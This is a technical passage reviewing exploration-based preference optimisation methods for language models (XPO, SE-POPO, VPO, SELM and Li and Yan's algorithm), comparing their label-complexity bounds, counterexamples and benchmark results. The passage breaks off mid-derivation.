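The 2024 preprint includes a small test, which Xie and colleagues left out of the published version. The test follows *RLHF Workflow* closely, with the same starting model, prompts, number of rounds and $\beta$. The labeller is that project's pairwise preference model. The current model generated two answers per prompt instead of eight. The baseline is the same training with $\alpha = 0$.

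| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
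| Final model from *RLHF Workflow* | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO leads by about two points on both chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed alone can move these win rates by 3 to 4 points, so a lead of this size could be due to chance. The three-point lead in mathematics is also modest, because each GSM8K score, based on 1,319 test questions, has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

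On other academic tests, the result depends on which ones are counted. XPO's final model beats iterative DPO's on all five tests in the main table, including GSM8K, but loses on all four in the appendix. Its largest loss is on TruthfulQA, where it scores 59.74% against 61.79%. Scores from different papers are not comparable. The *RLHF Workflow* model scored 23.1% on Arena-Hard in the XPO paper, but 29.1% in Dong and colleagues' own evaluation.

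More importantly, the experiment did not use the algorithm described above. According to the appendix of the preprint, Xie and colleagues drew both answers from $\pi_t$, a sampling rule they warn against in the same paper. They applied the bonus to the answers in the preference data, so it pushed the model away from its own recent answers instead of the reference policy's. Their most general theorem allows a partner that changes over time, but they bound its exploration term by coverability only when the partner is fixed. The table therefore shows the effect of adding a bonus to ordinary iterative DPO, not the effect of pairing $\pi_t$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

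The weight of the bonus, $\alpha$, was also very small: 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. When $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the DPO term changes the log-probability of each answer with weight $\beta/2 = 0.05$. If both terms average over the same pairs, that is 5,000 times the weight of the bonus. This ratio shrinks as training goes on, but a bonus this weak makes it less likely that exploration caused the two-point lead.

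### How a weak partner wastes labels

Even with exact optimisation and a small $C_{\text{cov}}$, the guaranteed error bound includes a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, so the number of labels needed to reach a given error grows with the square of this factor.

| $R_{\max}$ | $e^{2R_{\max}}$, in the error | $e^{4R_{\max}}$, in the number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 2 | 55 | 2,981 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 485 million |

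Part of this comes from a loose step in the proof. A lemma bounds errors in reward by errors in win probability times a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, although the slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of $R_{\max}$ is about $e^{-R_{\max}}$. The lemma treats small and large implied rewards separately, and moving the threshold between them from $2R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}+1$ reduces the factor to $e^{R_{\max}}$. The number of labels needed would then grow like $e^{2R_{\max}}$, as it does for GSHF.

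That dependence is still exponential. Xie and colleagues describe it as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and say it appears in all earlier guarantees. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, by Mingyu Chen and colleagues (2025), argues that it comes from the choice of which model to compare the current model against.

Suppose the reference policy's answers have a reward of 0, and the learner has to determine which of two new answers, with rewards of 5 and 6, is better. They win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time against a reference answer. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 4,000 comparisons, 2,000 for each answer. If the labeller compares the two new answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

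XPO's sampling rule therefore becomes less informative as the policy improves. At first, the current and reference policies give answers of similar quality, so each label is informative. Later, the current policy's answer nearly always wins, whether it is good or excellent. Online DPO avoids this problem because both answers improve, but it can miss rare answers. The learner needs to compare its answers with those of a policy that improves over time but stays fixed long enough to learn from.

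### SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues build such a partner in two loops. The inner loop, Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization (POPO), resembles XPO. In each of $T$ rounds it draws one answer from $\pi_t$ and the other from a fixed partner, $\pi_{\text{sam}}$, then refits the policy to all the pairs from that loop. The outer loop makes the method *self-exploring*, hence SE-POPO:

1. Set the partner to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
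2. Run POPO for $T$ rounds against this partner. The output is an even mixture of the policies from those rounds.
3. Make that output the new partner and return to step 2.
4. After $K$ runs of POPO, return the last output.

POPO also has a different bonus. XPO favours policies that imply a high value, and there is no natural ceiling on how high. POPO favours policies that, by their own implicit reward, expect to *beat the partner* often. Its loss is the DPO loss minus

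$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so once a policy's predicted win rate is near that limit, assuming even larger rewards barely raises it. This suits preference data because win rates can be estimated directly from the labels, whereas reward differences must be inferred through the flat part of the curve that relates them to win rates.

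The remaining problem is to turn a good win rate into a good reward. Let $y^*$ be the best answer to a prompt, $y$ the policy's answer and $y'$ the partner's. The central lemma of the paper applies when $y$ is at most one unit of reward better than $y'$:

$$r(y^*) - r(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^*\succ y') - P(y\succ y')\big].$$

If a policy beats the partner nearly as often as the best answer would, its reward must then be close to the best answer's, with a gap that depends only linearly on $R_{\max}$. If $y$ is more than one unit better than $y'$, the lemma does not apply, but the policy has clearly improved on its partner. Making it the next partner preserves that gain. Since rewards span only $R_{\max}$ units, about $R_{\max}$ such improvements are possible before the lemma applies, so the paper sets $K = \lceil R_{\max}\rceil$, which gives five runs of POPO for a reward range of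 5.

With high probability, SE-POPO reaches a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward using

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

labels, where $d$ is the number of features and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions. Chen and colleagues claim that this is the first such bound for the Bradley-Terry model that is polynomial in the reward range. The seventh power is not small: it is about 78,000 at $R_{\max} = 5$ and ten million at $R_{\max} = 10$. But $e^{4R_{\max}}$ at those values is 485 million and about $2\times10^{17}$. The other factors in the two bounds differ, so these numbers compare how fast the requirements grow and not how many labels either method needs.

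SE-POPO does not make lopsided comparisons any more informative. It arranges for the important comparisons to be between answers of similar quality.

Its main theorem assumes that win probabilities are a linear function of known features, which fits awkwardly with the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve. Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general settings in an appendix. The theorem also concerns reward without the KL penalty and requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, whereas XPO's bound covers the penalised objective at any fixed $\beta$, which is closer to how developers use these methods.

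### Testing SE-POPO

The full bonus requires fresh answers from the policy at every training step, because the policy appears inside the average. Chen and colleagues found this too slow. They tried reusing old answers with corrective weights, but the weights were unstable and the results very poor. Instead they dropped the policy's own answer from the bonus, which leaves

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

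They prove that the two versions differ by at most $\beta/2$ times a KL divergence, so the theory still holds if $\beta$ is small. The simplified bonus is similar to XPO's in that both lower the probability of the partner's answers, but XPO's does so with constant strength, whereas the simplified one weakens once an answer's probability has fallen far.

The experiment again ran for three rounds, starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with prompts from UltraFeedback and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. The first two columns of results use the same reward model as the judge.

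| Model after round 3 | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37% | 91.30% | 36.10% | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01% | 91.80% | 38.23% | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33% | 92.42% | 40.12% | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO comes first in every column that measures quality, but the paper's claim that the margins are large is hard to accept. Chen and colleagues argue that public benchmarks are weak evidence about an algorithm, because the judge differs from the labeller used in training. By that standard the first two columns matter most, and in them SE-POPO leads iterative DPO by about one point and XPO by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Its four-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is about as large as the variation that Xie and colleagues attribute to random seeds. Of nine academic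 tests, SE-POPO was best on four, iterative DPO on three and XPO on two.

XPO beat iterative DPO by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 here, almost the same as the 2.0 points in the original test. Because two groups found similar gains, a small real benefit is somewhat more plausible, although XPO did slightly worse than DPO on MT-Bench.

Both exploratory methods also produced answers about 4% longer than those of iterative DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, since lowering the probability of existing answers encourages the model to write longer ones. They expect the full POPO bonus to counteract this effect, because its extra term favours shorter answers, but they could not test it.

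A separate test bears directly on XPO's sampling rule. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO without any bonus, drawing either both answers from $\pi_t$ or one from $\pi_t$ and one from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. After two rounds the win rates over the starting model were nearly equal, 86.95% and 86.83%. After three rounds they were 91.24% and 89.44%. The paper also reports that average rewards barely moved between the second and third rounds with the reference partner, and rose more clearly when both answers came from the current model. (Its table shows the opposite for the third round, but two entries appear to be switched, since the value listed for the reference partner is the one that ordinary iterative DPO has elsewhere in the paper.)

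The model learns to beat $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ reliably and then improves little, as the argument about weak partners predicts. The result also suggests that Xie and colleagues may have lost nothing in practice by ignoring their own sampling rule, at least with large batches, which protect against unlucky early labels.

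## VPO, SELM and a comparison policy that changes each round

In XPO, the reference policy supplies the second answer in each pair, and the bonus pushes down that policy's answers. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) separated these two roles in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), which came out the same month as XPO. VPO draws both answers from the current policy, and its bonus can push against any policy the developer chooses. Sixteen months later, Li and Yan (2025) proved in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that both designs can waste an exponential number of labels. Their method changes the comparison policy every round.

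### An optimistic reward estimate

When labels are few, many different rewards explain them almost equally well. VPO chooses among these the reward that promises the most. Let $J^*(r)$ be the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward. Each round $t$ then has three steps:

1. Take a prompt, draw two answers from $\pi_t$, and add the labelled pair to the data.
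2. Fit the reward to all the pairs so far, with a bonus for a high achievable value:

$$r_{t+1} = \arg\min_r\Big\{-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big) - \alpha J^*(r)\Big\}.$$

3. Set $\pi_{t+1}$ to the optimal policy for $r_{t+1}$.

The first term is the usual maximum-likelihood loss. The second makes the estimate optimistic without any explicit measure of uncertainty. The first term prevents the estimate from overstating the reward of an answer that the labeller has judged many times, because doing so would make the recorded labels much less probable, but overstating the reward of an answer that the labeller has never seen does not increase this loss. Biasing a maximum-likelihood estimate in this way goes back to work from 1982 on controlling Markov chains.

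### The calibration policy

As written, step 2 has no solution, because adding a positive constant to every reward raises $J^*$ without changing the fit to the labels. In the example with answers A and B at $\beta = 0.5$, $J^*$ is 0.25 for rewards of 0 and 1 and 5.25 for rewards of 5 and 6. The second pair therefore scores better in the optimistic fit, and larger constants keep improving the score without limit.

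Cen and colleagues remove this freedom with a *calibration policy*, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. They allow only rewards that average zero over its answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = 0.$$

If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference policy, which gives B 10% of the time, the calibrated rewards are −0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and $J^*$ is 0.15.

Calibration also makes it possible to train the policy directly, as DPO does. Let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy for the reward $r$. As in the derivation of XPO's bonus, the best achievable value on prompt $x$ equals the reward of any answer minus $\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. One can therefore average this difference over answers from any policy, including $\pi_{\text{cal}}$:

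$$J^*(r) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The reward drops out in the last step because its calibrated average is zero. Every policy is optimal for some calibrated reward, so the constraint disappears as well. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, what remains is the DPO loss plus one term:

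$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi\Big\{-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,y_i^+)-\hat r(x_i,y_i^-)\big) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

When $\pi_{\text{cal}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, VPO's extra term is the same as XPO's bonus except for its scale. XPO's bonus grows with the number of rounds, whereas VPO adds a single average with a fixed weight.

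The bonus moves probability away from the answers that $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ gives, so the calibration policy determines what the method explores. In the example, a calibration policy that always gives A pushes the learner towards B, but one that always gives B pushes it towards A, the worse answer. Cen and colleagues leave finding the best calibration policy to later work.

### The regret bound and its exponential factor

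VPO's main theorem describes the reward as GSHF's does, with $d$ known features and weight vectors of length at most $R_{\max}$. With a suitable $\alpha$, the regret after $T$ rounds satisfies, with high probability,

$$\text{Regret} \le \tilde O\Big(e^{2R_{\max}+R_{\max}/\beta}\,\sqrt{\rho\,d\,T}\Big), \qquad \rho = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Labelling $M$ pairs per round instead of one divides the bound by $\sqrt{M}$. Cen and colleagues emphasise that the bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, as bounds do for standard methods when the learner observes rewards directly. But the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$ and $1/\beta$. GSHF's bound grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$ too, but not with $1/\beta$. At $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, VPO's factor is $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. With ten features and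 $\pi_{\text{cal}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the bound guarantees an average shortfall below 1 per round only after about 260 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The factor $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ in the regret bound comes from the way the labels are collected. Bounding the regret requires an accurate estimate of the reward difference between answers from $\pi_t$ and answers from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, but the labels compare two answers from $\pi_t$. If $\pi_t$ rarely gives the answers that are likely under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, few labels involve them. The proof accounts for this mismatch with the largest possible ratio between the two policies' probabilities of giving the same answer. That ratio can grow like $e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}$, and its square root appears in the bound.

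### The opposite sign for a fixed dataset

Reversing the sign of the bonus makes the learner pessimistic instead of optimistic, which suits settings where it cannot collect more labels. The loss then favours policies that keep giving the calibration policy's answers. Cen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the best worst-case value over rewards that fit the labels reasonably well.

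The pessimistic term corrects DPO's weakness on small samples. If B wins all three recorded comparisons with A, DPO drives the probability of A to zero. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\pi_{\text{cal}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\alpha = \sqrt{3}$ (the theorem's recommended value for three labels), pessimistic VPO gives B a probability of 0.52, compared with the true optimum of 0.45.

Cen and colleagues prove an error bound of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ labels if the data cover the optimal policy's answers. The bound contains $e^{R_{\max}}$ but no explicit factor of $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$.

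Another natural choice is to use the winning answers in the dataset as $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The extra term then raises the probability of these answers, much as in the earlier method DPO-Positive, which addresses DPO's tendency to make even preferred answers less likely.

The offline experiment uses ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions with a test set of 1,172. For each training question, Cen and colleagues paired the correct answer with each of three wrong ones. They trained Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, as well as Flan-T5-XL. VPO reached higher accuracy than DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 iterations and kept falling, while VPO's remained stable.

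This result fits the small example, since here too the same answer always wins. Stopping early would presumably have prevented much of DPO's decline. The experiment supports using the pessimistic term to guard against over-optimisation, but it doesn't test exploration, because the dataset was fixed.

### Online tests and SELM

Cen and colleagues first tested the optimistic version on simulated problems with ten answers and random rewards between 0 and 1. Averaged over 50 runs, a well-chosen $\alpha$ gave slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood during the first 100 iterations and less later. They set $\beta = 1$, so the optimal policy could make an answer at most 2.7 times as likely as before. The experiment therefore did not test the small values of $\beta$ at which the theory predicts trouble.

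The next test used TL;DR, the dataset of forum posts. A small PaLM 2 model wrote the summaries and a larger one labelled them. VPO's win rate over the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's, especially with a bonus weight of 0.1 rather than 0.01. Later in training VPO overtook online DPO, and in direct comparisons the larger weight did better. Cen and colleagues conjecture that more varied data caused the fluctuations.

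In these runs, the answers for the bonus came from a buffer of previously labelled pairs, so the bonus pushed the model away from answers it had recently given. But the theorem requires a fixed calibration policy that does not depend on the learner.

The third test is closest to the experiments with GSHF and XPO. It starts from the same fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B as GSHF's larger experiment and splits about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts into four parts. It runs one round of ordinary DPO and then three rounds of VPO, using a public model called PairRM to label the preferences.

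| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 20.53 | 16.69 | 7.53 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 22.12 | 19.82 | 7.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 22.19 | 19.88 | 7.46 |
| VPO, round 1 | 22.53 | 19.09 | 7.50 |
| VPO, round 2 | 21.84 | 18.78 | 7.62 |
| VPO, round 3 | 22.15 | 19.58 | 7.61 |

Cen and colleagues conclude that VPO beats DPO on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, this claim depends on comparing VPO's first round with DPO's third. After three rounds each, DPO is ahead by 0.04 points with the length correction and by 0.3 points without it. Xie and colleagues estimate that the random seed can change scores by 3 to 4 points, so these runs provide no evidence that the bonus helps. VPO's lead of 0.15 on MT-Bench in the last round is also small.

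The figures for iterative DPO come from Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), which also appeared in May 2024. Cen and colleagues followed SELM's training set-up and describe it as an empirical study of an algorithm similar to online VPO, with a different calibration policy. According to Li and Yan, that policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so SELM's objective is the loss above with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. They group SELM's sampling rule with XPO's, which pairs an answer from $\pi_t$ with one from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

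### Comparing two answers that do not matter

Li and Yan argue that VPO tests the wrong reward difference. Its bonus favours answers whose reward is uncertain relative to the calibration policy's answers, but VPO then compares those answers with one another rather than with the calibration policy's.

Their first counterexample has a single prompt and three answers. The good answer, G, has reward 1, and the poor answers, P and Q, have reward 0. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, and training starts from this policy. The calibration policy gives G more than half of the time and splits the rest evenly between P and Q.

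The trouble begins if neither answer in the first pair is G, which happens with probability 4/9. The label then contains no information about G. The optimistic fit is free to assign G any reward, and because the calibration policy mostly gives G, the calibrated value is highest when G looks as bad as possible. The fit therefore gives G a reward of 0 and at least one of P and Q a reward of $R_{\max}$. The next policy gives G with a probability of at most

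$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{R_{\max}/\beta}},$$

which is about one in 22,000 at $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The next pair will almost certainly omit G too, and the same reasoning applies again.

Li and Yan prove that if $R_{\max}$ is at least $3\beta$, then with a probability of at least $4/(9e)$, or 16%,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \ge \tfrac12 \quad\text{for every round } t \text{ with } 1 < t \le \tfrac12\,e^{R_{\max}/\beta}.$$

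At $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the delay lasts about 11,000 rounds. The actual shortfall at these values is above 0.9. At $\beta = 0.05$, the delay lasts about 240 million rounds.

No choice of $\alpha$ avoids this outcome. As long as G is missing from the data, the labels don't limit its reward, so even a tiny bonus determines it. The example also satisfies VPO's requirement that $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ stay close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, since the ratio $\rho$ is at most 3. The exponential dependence on $R_{\max}/\beta$ in VPO's regret bound is therefore not just a product of the proof.

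VPO can also get stuck when $\pi_{\text{cal}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which violates the proposition's condition, so the failure doesn't depend on the example's odd choice of a calibration policy that already prefers the right answer. With probability 2/9 the first pair compares P with Q. If P wins, the fit that explains this label best and also has the highest calibrated value gives P a reward of 1 and the other two answers a reward of 0. At $\beta = 0.1$ the next policy outputs P more than 99.99% of the time, and almost all later pairs compare P with itself. VPO gets stuck because its sampling rule draws both answers from $\pi_t$.

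The obvious fix is to draw the second answer from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is uniform in this example, G would be the second answer in a third of the pairs, and the learner would soon find that G is better than P. Li and Yan interpret XPO and SELM as applying this fix with $\pi_{\text{cal}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### A partner that always loses

Their second counterexample is aimed at that repair. There are again three answers. P has reward 0, G has reward $R_{\max}$, and the runner-up, H, has reward $R_{\max} - 2$. The reference policy gives G and H with probability $1/\kappa$ each and P the rest of the time, for some $\kappa$ of at least 4. (This $\kappa$ has nothing to do with the multiplier in GSHF's error bound.)

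The learner quickly finds out that G and H are both much better than P. It then has to choose between them, but nearly every comparison is with P, and both nearly always win. If the current policy's answer has never lost, the best fit gives G and H the same reward, $R_{\max}$, and the next policy gives them equally often. Li and Yan prove, for $\beta \le 1$ and $\kappa \le e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, that with a probability of at least 1/64 the shortfall stays at or above 0.01 for every round after the first, up to

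$$\min\{\kappa,\ \tfrac12\,e^{R_{\max}}\}.$$

(The proof contains a slip, treating H as if its reward were $R_{\max} - 1$. This affects the probability but not the mechanism.)

With $R_{\max} = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 11{,}000$, the limit is 11,000 rounds. The guaranteed shortfall is 0.01, but the actual one is 0.93, because half of the answers are H when nearly all should be G. If the policy gives G and H equally often over these rounds, P is expected to beat G about 0.25 times and H about 1.8 times. The reference policy will supply G or H only about twice. Comparing G and H directly would show which is better after a handful of labels, since G beats H 88% of the time.

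The result doesn't contradict XPO's theorem, whose error bound is $(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/T}$ without constants and logarithms. Here the coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 3, because there are only three answers, and $V_{\max}$ can be 10. The three relevant numbers are then far apart:

| At $R_{\max} = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\kappa = 11{,}000$ | Rounds |
|---|---|
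| Li and Yan's lower bound: the shortfall can persist for | 11,000 |
| Comparisons with P needed to tell G from H by two standard errors | about 36,000 |
| XPO's theorem guarantees a shortfall below 0.93 after | about $3\times10^{20}$ |

XPO eventually learns which answer is better, as its theorem guarantees. The lower bound applies only to a period long before that guarantee takes effect. Even with the tighter version of the lemma, which reduces $e^{2R_{\max}}$ to $e^{R_{\max}}$, the guarantee starts at roughly $7\times10^{11}$ rounds. In this example, the number of rounds XPO actually needs is much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound, but it still grows like $e^{R_{\max}}$.

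Li and Yan describe the guarantees for VPO, XPO and SELM together as depending exponentially on terms such as $R_{\max}/\beta$. This is accurate for VPO, whose bound contains that factor explicitly, but needs qualification for XPO. With a short list of answers, coverability is at most the number of answers, so XPO's bound is exponential in $R_{\max}$ but not in $1/\beta$. The second counterexample is consistent with this, because its delay does not depend on $\beta$. Drawing the second answer from the reference policy therefore protects against the first counterexample but does not remove the problem of lopsided comparisons.

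### Comparing successive policies

In Li and Yan's own algorithm, the calibration policy is whatever the current policy happens to be. Each round $t$ has three steps:

1. Draw one answer from the previous policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, and one from the current policy, $\pi_t$. Add the labelled pair to the data.
2. Fit a reward with values between 0 and $R_{\max}$, with a bonus for the value it promises beyond the average reward of $\pi_t$:

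$$r_{t+1} = \arg\max_{r}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\big(r(y_i^+)-r(y_i^-)\big) + \alpha_t\Big(J^*(r) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}[r(y)]\Big)\Big\}.$$

3. Set $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_{t+1}(y)/\beta}$.

The KL penalty still measures distance from the original reference policy. The method therefore has the same target throughout, unlike iterative DPO with resets.

Because of the bonus, $\pi_{t+1}$ favours answers that might be better than those of $\pi_t$. The next round draws one answer from each of these two policies, so the labeller judges the same difference that the learner was optimistic about. VPO's sampling rule does not match its bonus in this way. The comparison policy also improves along with the learner, so its answers do not become far worse than the learner's, unlike the reference policy's answers in XPO.

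In the first counterexample, suppose that P has beaten Q once and the policy almost always gives P. VPO would keep giving P. Li and Yan's bonus now measures value relative to P, so the fit lowers P's reward and raises G's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the bonus weights that the theorem requires, the next policy gives G about half of the time. The labeller then has an even chance of comparing G with P, and G wins such comparisons 73% of the time. In the second counterexample, once two successive policies both split their answers between G and H, half of the pairs compare G with H directly.

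Li and Yan write the algorithm with an explicit reward, but VPO's derivation also works with $\pi_{\text{cal}} = \pi_t$ if one drops the limits on the reward. The bonus then becomes

$$\alpha_t\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[\log\pi(y)\big],$$

which lowers the probability of the current policy's own answers. Two earlier experiments had already done something close to this. The XPO test on Llama 3 applied its bonus to the model's recent answers, and the VPO runs on TL;DR drew them from a buffer. Both took the two answers in a pair from the same policy, however, so neither tested the new sampling rule. Anthropic's practice of comparing answers from different snapshots of the model comes closer to it, but had no exploration bonus.

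SE-POPO addresses the same problem by replacing its comparison policy after each of about $R_{\max}$ long runs. Li and Yan replace theirs every round, which is simpler but leaves the learner without a fixed policy to measure progress against.

### The bound and its assumptions

The theorem applies to a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with no prompts and a finite list of $A$ answers. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner finds the exact maximum in step 2. One further assumption links the reference policy to human preferences. There must be numbers $\tau$ and $\kappa$, both at least 1, such that for any two answers $y$ and $y'$,

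$$e^{r(y)-r(y')} \ge \tau \quad\text{implies}\quad \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} \ge \frac1\kappa.$$

Under this assumption, if one answer is better than another by at least $\log\tau$, the reference policy may favour the worse one by a factor of at most $\kappa$. In the example with A and B, $\kappa = 9$ is enough. Li and Yan consider the assumption reasonable because supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations already roughly aligns the reference policy with people's preferences.

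With a suitable schedule for $\alpha_t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is then, with high probability, at most

$$\Big(\tau + \kappa^{\beta}\,T^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}\Big)\times\text{a polynomial in } A,\ R_{\max}\text{ and }\log T.$$

Neither $e^{R_{\max}}$ nor $e^{1/\beta}$ appears. The price is a slower rate in $T$. Earlier bounds grow like $T^{1/2}$ for every $\beta$, while this exponent rises with $\beta$:

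| $\beta$ | Exponent of $T$ | Factor by which rounds must grow to halve the average shortfall | $\kappa^\beta$ for $\kappa = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 8.0 | 1,000 |

At the values of $\beta$ common in language-model training, the slowdown is negligible. A reference policy that rarely gives the good answers also does little harm, because $\kappa$ enters only through $\kappa^\beta$. If the partner is instead the reference policy, regret in the second counterexample grows at least in proportion to $\kappa$, up to the limit set by $e^{R_{\max}}$.

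The unusual exponent comes from how the proof treats pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. Measuring such a reward gap precisely takes a number of labels that grows exponentially with the gap. The learner does not need this precision if it soon stops giving the worse answer, because the pair then rarely comes up. This happens when $\beta$ is small, but a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it continues to give the worse answer and the comparisons that need many labels keep occurring. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have a slower rate of this kind. They do not know whether their exponent is the best possible.

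If $\beta = 0$, so that only reward counts, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ with no assumption about the reference policy. The paper also gives an alternative to its main assumption, which is that $e^{r(y)-r(y')}$ is at most $\mu$ times $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')$. The exponent of $T$ is then $(2\beta+1)/(3\beta+2)$, which is 0.6 instead of 0.667 at $\beta = 1$.

Li and Yan believe their method is the first for this problem with regret polynomial in every parameter. This is compatible with SE-POPO's guarantee, which is also polynomial in $R_{\max}$ but bounds the number of labels needed to reach a high reward without a KL penalty.

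The full bound is polynomial but can still be large, because it contains $A^3R_{\max}^2$. In the second counterexample, with the values used above, it guarantees an average shortfall below 0.93 after about 130 million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This is far fewer than $3\times10^{20}$ but still enormous for a choice among three answers.

For a language model, the dependence on $A$ is a more serious obstacle. The bandit setting treats every answer as unrelated to the others, so each needs its own labels, which is impractical for text. VPO's theorem has exponential factors, but it depends on the number of features instead of the number of answers. Starting from finite problems is normal in this field. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a monograph that Li and Yan co-wrote, calls a full understanding of these problems an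 indispensable first step towards methods that generalise. Li and Yan describe the extension to prompts as an open problem, and their paper reports no experiments on language models or in simulation.

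## Drawing pairs from mixtures of the current and reference models

Li and Yan's method needs a copy of the previous policy to compare against. DPO already keeps the current and reference policies in memory, and a sampler can blend their probabilities into new distributions without extra training. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, did this to make DPO converge in fewer updates. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, arrived at similar distributions while trying to make DPO's gradient point in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. Neither method uses an exploration bonus or GSHF's uncertainty estimates.

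### Pairs that DPO undervalues

Take one prompt and two answers from the current policy. Let $\Delta r$ be the true reward gap between them and $\Delta\hat r$ the gap in implicit reward. Feng and colleagues show that the gradient of the true objective is

$$\nabla J(\pi_t) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_t}\big[(\Delta r - \Delta\hat r)\,\nabla\Delta\hat r\big],$$

while a DPO update on the same pairs moves the model along

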